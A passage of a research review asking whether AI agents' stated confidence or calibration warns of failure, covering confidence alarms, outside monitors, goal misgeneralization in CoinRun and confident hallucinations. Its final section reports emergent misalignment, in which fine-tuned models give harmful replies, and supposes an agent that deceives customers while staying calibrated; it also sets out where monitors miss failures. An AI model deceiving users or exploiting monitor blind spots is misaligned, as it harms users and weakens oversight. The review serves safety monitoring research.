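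These figures would make a poor alarm. An operator who stopped every run with confidence below 80% at the halfway point would catch 62% of the failing runs, but 32% of the stopped runs would have succeeded, compared with 38% if runs were stopped at random. At the end of the run, only 5% of the runs below the same threshold are successes, but the threshold catches just 46% of the failures. The operator would also have to guess when a run was halfway through, because the researchers could locate that point only after the run had finished.

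Calibration was poor throughout, but better at the end than halfway through. At the halfway point, mean confidence was 77% while only 31% of the runs went on to succeed, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.46. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65% and ECE to 0.34.

The halfway gap may exaggerate the agents' overconfidence about the task. In the main prompt, Li and colleagues asked agents how likely the current step was to turn up relevant information, and an agent can be right about that and still fail to answer the question. The researchers also tried two prompts about the final answer, using one model on two benchmarks. Early confidence was still a weak predictor, so the wording alone doesn't explain the poor AUROC.

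### Agents that change direction

Li and colleagues attribute much of the problem to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In their example, the agent had to name someone who was headmaster of a school between the 1940s and 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

| Step | What the agent did | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Searched for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70%, 65% |
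| 3 | Switched to headmasters with a Nobel-winning student | 60% |
| 4 | Combined the Nobel and ambassador clues | 55% |
| 5–7 | Found Francis L. Bartels and checked the details | 85%, 90%, 95% |

An alarm set at 60% confidence would have stopped this run at step 4, just before the agent found the right answer. Such an alarm also misses failures when an agent is confident in a line of search that won't find the answer.

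A text search for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found at least one switch in approach in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. In the five steps before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation had risen to 0.3–0.5. For one model on BrowseComp, confidence became more predictive after the last switch in every group of questions when split by difficulty.

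This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when confidence is more informative. On HLE, the search found switches in only 37% of runs, yet early confidence was a weak signal there too. The true share on HLE may be higher, because the search missed about a quarter of the switches that a human reader marked in a sample of BrowseComp runs. Even if the explanation is right, an operator can't use it directly, because they can't know during a run whether a switch will be the last.

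### Stepping in or trying again

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on low confidence. One has the agent pause to reflect and replan whenever its confidence drops below 80%. The other lets the run finish and restarts the task if the final confidence is below 90%, telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, retrying gave higher accuracy with both models and on all three benchmarks.

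The two methods differ in what they do as well as when they do it, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Retrying also suits web research because a failed search changes nothing, whereas an agent that deletes a file or sends a payment may do damage before anyone reads its final confidence.

An agent's behavior may give an earlier signal of failure than its stated confidence. In a small experiment, a stronger model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's partial BrowseComp runs and looked for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. The table gives the AUROC for each signal.

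| Share of run completed | Agent's stated confidence | Outside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The monitor performed better until the agent finished. An AUROC of 0.68 is still modest, and the result comes from one pair of models on one benchmark.

### Coding agents

A coding agent's actions leave lasting changes, which makes it harder to abandon a bad approach. Li and colleagues reasoned that early confidence should therefore predict more, and tested this on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. These are the AUROCs for stated confidence, with the research figures averaged over the three benchmarks:

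| Model | Research, halfway | Research, end | Coding, halfway | Coding, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Agents also switched paths less on the coding tasks, about twice per run. For the larger Qwen model, AUROC was already 0.76 a fifth of the way through a run, which is the best evidence here for a usable mid-run signal.

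*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), another study of coding, found much less. It used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which asks agents to make substantial changes to real software. For each task, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after reading the finished code. This agent could read files but not run tests. Each cell gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

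| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Standard review afterwards | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Review told to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
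| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

Confidence fell during the work whether or not the work was going well. Claude's estimate dropped in 97% of its runs, by an average of 46 points when the run succeeded and 38 points when it failed, so an alarm on falling confidence would have gone off almost every time. Between a quarter and half of the way through, Claude's estimates became better calibrated (ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19) but less useful for picking out failures (AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52).

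Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. In one case, a one-line fix failed after a standard reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer told to look for bugs had noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

Whether this kind of review detects failures better depends on the model. For GPT, it lowered estimates by 11 points on correct code and 12 on faulty code, almost the same as subtracting a constant. Refitting the original estimates to the outcomes reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting review. For Gemini and Claude, the review lowered estimates more on faulty code than on correct code (18 points versus 5 for Gemini, and 16 versus 8 for Claude), but neither difference was statistically significant.

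The two coding studies are hard to reconcile fully because they used different models and tasks, and because Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent for the estimate, while Li and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. Chance could also account for part of the gap, since Kaddour and colleagues used only 100 tasks per model and report 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.13 around each AUROC. Until someone runs both methods on the same tasks, the encouraging TerminalBench figures are a weak basis for trusting mid-run confidence in coding generally.

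### Reading the whole run

Better use of token probabilities can improve the estimate once a run is complete. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, argue that confidence in the last step is too optimistic because it ignores weak steps earlier on. If a task needs $T$ independent subgoals and the agent achieves subgoal $t$ with probability $p_t$, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t.$$

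If a task has ten subgoals and an agent has an independent 0.95 chance of completing each one, its chance of completing the whole task is only about 0.60, even though it may be 95% sure of its final step.

The method turns the token probabilities of a whole run into 48 numbers. These include the entropy of the first and last steps, the change in confidence between them, and how much confidence fluctuates during the run. A logistic regression, trained on a few hundred runs with known outcomes, uses these numbers to estimate the probability of success. The table compares this estimate with the average token probability in the last step.

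| Benchmark | AUROC, last step | AUROC, whole run | ECE, last step | ECE, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, factual questions | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.101 | 0.068 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.614 | 0.706 | 0.424 | 0.102 |
| HLE, very hard expert questions | 0.604 | 0.644 | 0.686 | 0.031 |

On HLE, the method greatly reduced ECE but barely improved AUROC. Its Brier score was 0.09, the same score a constant forecast of 10% would get if 10% of the runs succeeded. Most of the gain in calibration may therefore come from learning that the agent usually fails.

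The method also has to be trained on runs similar to those it will be used on. A version trained on SimpleQA worked about as well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, as one trained there directly, but on GPQA its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a version trained on GPQA. A version trained on MMLU-Pro ranked HLE runs as well as one trained on HLE (both had an AUROC of about 0.64), but its ECE was 0.504, compared with 0.031. A version trained on seven other benchmarks together was better calibrated on GAIA than one trained on GAIA itself, with an ECE of 0.118 compared with 0.142.

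These results are consistent with Li and colleagues' findings, because Zhang and colleagues also needed data from the end of the run. They fitted the regression 40 times across the eight benchmarks. Among the features that most often ranked as most important, those from the last step ranked first 12 times and those from the first step 3 times. They suggest training a version on partial runs to give early warning, but they haven't tested one. They prove that an ideal forecast based on their features can't get worse as more of the run becomes available, but the proof doesn't show whether the forecast is any good at the halfway point.

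### Training agents to predict the outcome

Hathidara tried to train an agent to signal failure early. The agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, stated its confidence at every step of a task. The reward used the same Brier penalty that Damani and colleagues applied to single answers, but it compared the confidence at each step with the outcome of the whole run.

The main live test used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores in which the untrained agent succeeded 20% of the time. Hathidara trained four versions of the agent with slightly different rewards. In the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, with no loss in task success.

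Much of the improvement in ECE comes from learning how rare success is. Only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful runs, which implies that failed runs were roughly four times as long as successful ones. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would have an ECE near zero but couldn't tell successful runs from failed ones. Run length also distorts AUROC. A rule that ignores the agent's confidence and predicts a lower chance of success with each step scored 0.82 over all steps, higher than the untrained agent's 0.74. In the first three steps, the same rule is no better than chance, so the early gains can't come from run length.

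Hathidara then asked whether the agent was recognizing hard tasks or failing attempts. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty. On that comparison, the early AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant improvement in any version. Training had taught the agent to recognize tasks it would fail, but had not made it significantly better at recognizing which attempts at a given task would fail.

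In another game, TextWorld, training did raise the early AUROC within tasks by a statistically significant amount. But over the first three steps it rose only from 0.48 (slightly below chance) to 0.51 (about chance). Hathidara also couldn't rule out that the agent had simply become better at reporting its confidence in the required format.

Knowing that a task is hard helps an operator decide whether to start it or give it to a person. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, estimates made before the work began served the same purpose, and for GPT and Claude they were at least as good as any the estimating agent made during the run. Neither result gives the operator a reason to interrupt one attempt and let another continue.

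### Mistakes that pass unnoticed

An agent can warn of a failing attempt only if its confidence changes when it makes a mistake. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether this happens, using mathematics problems instead of tasks with tools. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved the problems step by step, and after each step they stated their confidence in that step and in all their work so far. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first mistake in each of 2,017 faulty solutions. In a separate check against known errors, it had found the exact step 85% of the time.

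Each model's average confidence that the solution was still on track was between 95.1% and 99.9% at the step containing the first mistake. Llama's confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of its mistakes, but also at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. The other models' confidence fell that far at no more than 1.6% of their mistakes. The AUROC for detecting errors was between 0.50 and 0.56 when comparing steps at the same position. Models in Şenol's 100-turn conversations also kept working consistently from figures that were already wrong.

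The models could still act on low confidence when it was supplied to them. Theron replaced the stated confidence at the faulty step with either 95% or 10% and let the model continue. With the lower figure, the share of solutions that ended in the right answer rose from 21% to 28% for Qwen, from 11% to 21% for Llama, from 5% to 8% for Mistral and from 2% to 25% for Phi-4. Adding an instruction to recheck earlier steps whenever confidence fell below 50% raised Phi-4's share to 39%.

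Inserted doubt also made models abandon correct work. Suppose a monitor's flags are right with probability $\pi$, and that inserting doubt raises the success rate by $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ after a real mistake but lowers it by $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ after a sound step. The intervention helps on average only if

$$\pi > \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}} + \Delta_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Without the extra instruction, Llama gained 10.2 points after mistakes and lost 13.0 after sound steps, so at least 56% of the flags had to be right for a net gain. The minimum was 36% for Qwen and 67% for Mistral. The models' own confidence could hardly provide flags that accurate, because it barely changed when they made mistakes.

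Models that reason at length before acting also respond to doubt indiscriminately. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted one sentence into the reasoning of nine such models, just before they chose between answering a question and calling a tool for help. The sentence expressed either confidence or doubt in the answer. Doubt led to more tool calls than confidence did, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But only 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's ability, two percentage points more than if decisions had been changed at random. A decision suited the model's ability if the model called the tool on a question it would have got wrong alone, or answered one it would have got right.

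## Which failures come with no loss of confidence?

A model can fail with full confidence when what has changed doesn't affect how it chooses its output. For example, a game-playing agent can run past its goal, and a language model can give the same wrong answer every time. Alarms based on confidence miss many of these failures, whatever threshold the operator sets. Other detectors catch some of them but work best when their developers already know what kind of change to look for.

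### Keeping the skills but losing the goal

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent trained by reinforcement learning keeps its skills after a shift but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In the video game CoinRun, the agent started at the left of each level, avoided enemies and obstacles, and earned a reward only for reaching a coin. On the training levels, the coin was always next to the wall at the far right. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still got through the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to move right, which in training had always led to the coin.

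Their formal definition compares two explanations of a run $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions that the agent produced:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the run if the agent is pursuing some reward $R$, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability if the agent is a device that follows some rule $d$ with no goal. The weights $\eta$ measure how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward on the new levels, but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. Confidence isn't part of the definition, so an agent can meet it while being completely sure of every action.

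The CoinRun agent's action probabilities show how clearly one action beats the others at moving right, which is the standard it has learned. A coin in the middle of the level doesn't make the best way to move right any harder to choose, so the agent has no reason to be unsure. Suppose it gives "jump right" a probability of 0.90 at a certain ledge. If someone puts the coin on that ledge, jumping is still the best way to move right, so the probability stays at about 0.90.

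A learner that considered several explanations of its rewards would have reason to be uncertain, because the training levels fit both "reach the coin" and "move right", and these rules lead to different actions once the coin has moved. D3M, the alarm based on disagreement between models that fit the training data equally well, is designed to use this kind of ambiguity. But Langosco and colleagues found the same behavior across several random seeds, so agents trained separately on these levels would probably all run past the coin without disagreeing.

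Placing the coin at a random location in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it on the test levels.

### An agent that asks for help too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether uncertainty could warn of this failure. They trained one agent on the ordinary CoinRun levels and an expert agent on levels with moved coins, then ran the ordinary agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever its action probabilities indicated uncertainty, the agent asked for help and took the expert's action for that step.

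The five measures of uncertainty tested included the highest action probability and the entropy of all the action probabilities. The thresholds for asking for help came from the training levels. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its highest action probability fell below the 20th percentile of the values recorded in training.

The agent collected more coins with any of the five measures than with no help, and the measures did not differ significantly. But it mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin, so the signal usually came too late to serve as an early warning. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. One likely reason is that training runs ended as soon as the agent touched the coin at the wall, so standing there with the level still running was unfamiliar.

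Asking the expert for help at random moments worked significantly better than using any of the uncertainty measures to decide when to ask, even though the overall share of requests was the same. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the random requests came earlier in the level, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

The agent's uncertainty was also distributed in much the same way before and after the shift. A threshold set at a given percentile of the training values led the agent to ask for help on very nearly that percentage of steps in the test levels, although the expert's actions may have influenced this by changing the situations the agent met. An operator watching average confidence would have seen almost no change in it while the agent was missing its coins.

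### What the agent does not represent

Trinh and colleagues trained two selectors on the test levels to find out how much better a request strategy could be. At each step, a selector chose between the ordinary agent's action and the expert's. One selector received the raw game image, while the other received only the features from the layer just before the ordinary agent's output. The table shows how often each selector chose the expert.

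| Selector's input | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The selector given the raw image called on the expert only when there was a coin to collect. The selector given the agent's features called on the expert less often when the coin was present. It had learned to call on the expert near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be, and this worked well even without any information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. The agent didn't need to learn to recognize the coin, because it could earn its reward during training without doing so.

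The conclusion fits the results, but the evidence is indirect. The features might have contained some information about the coin that was hard to extract, and the selector might have relied on ledges because they were good enough. A classifier trained to locate the coin from the agent's features would be a more direct test.

If the diagnosis is right, no adjustment to the confidence measure can solve the problem. Let $\phi(s)$ be the agent's internal representation of a situation $s$, and suppose its confidence is some function $g$ of that representation. Then

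$$\phi(s) = \phi(s') \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(\phi(s)) = g(\phi(s')).$$

If a level with the coin in the middle and a level without it produce the same representation, any measure computed from that representation, such as entropy or the highest probability, will also be the same for both. Recalibration only changes $g$, so it can't separate them either.

### Later tests of asking for help

Some of the same researchers followed this up on a much larger scale. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. It deducted a penalty for each request and scored the methods over a range of penalty sizes.

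Asking at random remained a strong strategy and beat more sophisticated methods in several of the 19 environments. No method was best in more than 3 of them. Simple confidence measures significantly outperformed Deep SVDD, a detector of unfamiliar inputs, in 10 environments.

Danesh and colleagues also looked for the source of the weakness. Developers have to choose a threshold before deployment, without seeing the test conditions. Choosing it perfectly improved results only slightly in most environments. Replacing the methods with policies trained on the test conditions improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. Those policies generally did better with raw observations, which helped in 15 environments, than with only the agent's features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't learn useful, easily extractable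 information about its own uncertainty.

The benchmark includes CoinRun, but the test levels differ from the training levels in difficulty, not in the coin's position. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether newer methods would detect goal misgeneralization, though it does strengthen the general case against relying on an agent's confidence.

### Language models that are certain, wrong and able to answer correctly

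A language model can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when it is able to give the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, named such cases CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". A *hallucination* here is a factually wrong answer. Each case has to meet three conditions:

1. The model answers the question correctly in all of six attempts.
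2. After a small change to the prompt, such as an introduction in the style of a child asking for help with a school project, the model answers wrongly.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold, which the researchers set to separate right from wrong answers as well as possible.

The study measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 10% to 40% of the wrong answers that met the first two conditions also met the third.

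A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more natural prompts and found a similar range of 9% to 43%. Even telling a model to be truthful and accurate could cause an error. This instruction changed one Llama model's answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

These percentages are shares of a small group of errors. With natural prompts, Mistral 7B wrongly answered about 5% of the trivia questions it had consistently answered correctly, and about 18% of those errors had a high token probability. So roughly 1% of the questions it had previously gotten right produced a high-certainty error. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the figure was closer to 4%.

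The percentages alone don't show that these errors are a distinct kind, because some wrong answers will exceed any imperfect threshold. Better evidence is that many of the same errors recur when the prompt style changes. For the chat version of Mistral, the high-certainty errors under two prompt styles overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of its errors of the same size.

Simhi and colleagues then tested methods that withhold an answer when the model is uncertain, and all of them missed a significant share of the hallucinations. A stricter threshold would catch more, but it would also reject more correct answers. In the *HACK* experiments, classifiers that use the model's internal activations did better on high-certainty errors than the certainty-based methods. The models in both studies date from 2024 and have 7 to 27 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to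 current systems.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

CHOKE covers only errors on questions the model is able to answer correctly, so it excludes stable false beliefs. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a class of errors that includes them. It called an error *self-consistent* if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. The table shows how well several detectors separated right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

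| Detector | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to fail, because the researchers chose errors on which the samples agreed. The other rows are more informative. Even the classifier that used the model's activations did clearly worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that these errors resemble correct answers inside the model as well as in its output.

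Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more errors that they repeated consistently. Checking whether samples agree therefore misses a larger share of the bigger models' errors.

Estimates of how common such errors are depend on what researchers count. *OSCAR* (2026) reports that 9% to 20% of hallucinations by LLaDA-8B, a small language model, showed no disagreement across samples. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) covers only confident errors by post-trained models, and reports that the model repeated the same invented name or fact in 68.4% of them. In that study, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for pretrained models but only 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones.

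Confidence still has some value as a warning sign. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 measures of uncertainty on three older models. Their link with hallucination was often weak, but strong for several measures in some settings. The measures' rankings changed substantially between tasks and models.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers agree more

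Reasoning before answering makes models more accurate, but it also makes their remaining errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) showed this with Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the result.

Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, this probability is

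$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, if six wrong answers split into groups of three, two and one, then $C = (6 + 2 + 0)/30 = 0.27$. If all six are the same, $C = 1$. The table gives averages for the model with 32 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME, olympiad mathematics | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.61 | 0.74 |
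| MMLU-Pro, hard exam questions | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The probability rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five benchmarks. Althoubi could restrict nine of these comparisons to problems on which both modes made at least two errors, and the probability rose in all nine. The increase therefore doesn't come only from reasoning leaving just the hardest problems unsolved.

Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. An operator would therefore see fewer errors, but agreement between samples would be less likely to reveal each one. Token probabilities are not a safe substitute, because in the smaller model a higher answer probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

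### Where the missing-representation argument applies

A model's confidence can reflect only the distinctions it has learned to make. CoinRun is the clearest case. Unlike the extreme inputs on which ReLU networks become more certain, its test levels looked ordinary apart from the position of one small object.

A stable false belief has a similar effect. Suppose 90% of the training passages that name a book's author name the wrong person. A model that has learned the text perfectly will give the wrong author a probability of about 0.90. It is calibrated to its sources, and it has learned nothing that would distinguish this question from one the sources get right. Training the model to report its confidence may not help, because on unfamiliar topics its reports tend to follow how consistent its answers are.

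The argument explains CHOKE less well, because in those cases the model does have the relevant knowledge. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues adjusted models' activations in the direction associated with right answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of hallucinations on questions the models could answer, but only 5% to 7% on questions they couldn't. At least some of the knowledge was therefore still available inside the model when it gave the wrong answer, even though its output probabilities didn't reflect that. A monitor that reads activations has more useful information in these cases than in CoinRun.

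### Could a different detector catch these failures?

If a model's confidence depends only on what the model represents, a detector that uses the raw input might catch changes the model doesn't represent. Trinh and colleagues tried this with Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar observations close to a central point and flags any observation that lands far from it. It barely outperformed the agent's action uncertainty when given raw images and did better when given the agent's internal features, but neither version beat asking for help at random. When it used the internal features, its requests for help didn't correlate with the coin appearing in the middle of the level.

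The raw image contained the necessary information, because the selector trained on the test levels used it. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the detector failed because the coin takes up very few pixels compared with backgrounds, ground and monsters. An anomaly detector measures how unusual an image is overall and doesn't account for a small coin mattering more than a large change of scenery. Detectors of unfamiliar photographs have similar trouble with new classes that share the style of familiar ones.

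A second model could help detect these errors if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This is why adding a second model's activations improved detection, and larger second models helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B's errors on science questions, a classifier on the model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding activations from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.845, and adding those from a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. But the larger Llama model's activations alone reached 0.874, so most of that gain may come from using a more knowledgeable model. A developer monitoring the strongest model available wouldn't have a more knowledgeable one to use.

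Other evidence suggests that strong models share more of their errors. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that GPT-4.1's answers on GPQA were wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed. Ding also compared GPT-4.1's answers with those of three Claude models on 46 of the questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with the 38% expected if their errors were unrelated. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12 (50%), compared with an expected 27%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

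If GPT-4.1 got about half of these 46 questions wrong, as it did on GPQA generally, an alarm triggered by disagreement with Sonnet would have missed about 40% of those errors, and one triggered by disagreement with Opus would have missed about a quarter. These are rough figures from a small exploratory test, and some of the questions may have had faulty answer keys. The overlap in errors is higher than Tan and colleagues found, partly because GPQA has only three wrong options per question and because they counted an error as shared only if the second model also made it consistently.

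How much a second model helps therefore depends on how its training differed. Another agent trained on the original CoinRun levels would probably run past the coin too. Trinh and colleagues' expert could help because it had trained on levels with moved coins. Developers have to think of moving the coin before they can train such an expert, and at that point they can add a few of those levels to the original agent's training instead.

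## Does calibration warn of harmful or misaligned behavior?

No good evidence shows that loss of calibration warns of harmful or misaligned behavior. A model can behave harmfully while staying perfectly calibrated. Training that makes a model misbehave sometimes also makes it less truthful or changes the probabilities it assigns, so a link is possible. But in the one study that shows the order of events, truthfulness seldom declined before behavior did. A limited search of research papers found no study that measured calibration itself before and during the onset of misaligned behavior.

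### Being right and behaving well

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks at 90% confidence and completes 900 of them. After an update, it still completes 900, but in 180 of those it deceives a customer to complete the task. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero before and after the update, because ECE measures only how closely the agent's confidence matches its success rate.

An operator could redefine "right" to mean "acceptable to the developers". Accuracy would then fall from 90% to 72%, and the confidence gap would rise to +0.18 if the agent's confidence still referred to finishing the task. But the gap would appear only as the deception happened, so it would give no advance warning. Computing it also requires someone to judge which actions were deceptive, and that person could simply count the deceptions.

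An agent's confidence would drop before it misbehaved only if it were unsure whether its conduct was acceptable. An agent that has learned to treat the conduct as normal has no reason to be unsure, just as the agent that ran past its coin had none.

### Why conduct and truthfulness might fail together

The best test case is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

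*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that the effect occurs because the narrow training erodes earlier instruction tuning. In a Qwen coding model, instruction tuning had changed one direction in the activations for insecure code and another for toxic replies, and the two directions closely matched. If safe behavior in many areas depends on a few shared structures like this, damage to them could also affect honesty or how the model expresses uncertainty.

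In some experiments, dishonesty or overconfidence rose alongside other misaligned traits. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, an honesty test, from 56.3% to 46.2%. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues trained Qwen models on false answers and tracked eight character traits in their activations. Overconfidence, dishonesty and a tendency to manipulate grew most.

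Misaligned models can remain competent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment to include only changes in behavior that don't come from a loss of capability. Its benchmark scores eight kinds of misconduct, including deception and hallucination, and the results show that models with similar overall rates of misconduct can misbehave in very different ways. A signal tied to factual errors might therefore respond to one misaligned model but not to another with the same overall rate.

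### What happens to a model's probabilities

Giordani compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model: the pretrained version, the instruction-tuned version, and a misaligned version made by training the instruction-tuned one on insecure code. Giordani ran each version on 400 examples from nine datasets and measured the average entropy of its next-token predictions. Higher entropy means the model spreads its probability over more tokens.

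| Text | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 2.19 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 1.98 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| Insecure code | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Toxic replies | 1.48 | 1.14 | 1.25 |

On all nine datasets, both harmless and harmful, the misaligned model was less certain than the instruction-tuned model but more certain than the pretrained one. An alarm on token entropy might therefore have detected the change in the model. But Giordani did not include a version trained on secure code, so any further training might have the same effect. Entropy was also measured only before and after training, and entropy over the wording of a given text isn't the model's confidence that an answer is right.

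Pretrained models are usually better calibrated than the assistants made from them, so if Giordani is correct that misaligned models partly revert to their pretrained state, calibration might improve as behavior gets worse. An operator watching for a rise in ECE would then see a fall. Nobody appears to have checked this.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports that ranged over five levels of wrongness. None of the answers was harmful in itself. In mathematics, the rate of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on mildly wrong answers to over 60% after training on the most wrong ones, while the model lost little general ability.

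The trained models gave false answers to open-ended questions, but when they had to choose between options, their probabilities still favored the true one. A labelled probe set of multiple-choice questions could therefore give fairly good results while the model was telling users falsehoods.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained separate models on false facts about 12 recent events, one fact per model. Every model asserted its false fact, so they used a classifier on the activations to estimate how strongly each model still represented the true version as true. Models that did so more strongly also misbehaved more elsewhere, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions and one clear exception. Presenting the same falsehood as part of a coherent story led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, apparently because the model came to represent the falsehood as true.

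These results suggest that an operator could watch for disagreement between the answer a model gives and the answer its probabilities favor, even without knowing the right answer. But the researchers compared models before and after training, so the results don't show whether the disagreement appears before the misconduct. They also didn't report calibration error. A model that gives a false answer would show no disagreement if its probabilities also favored that answer.

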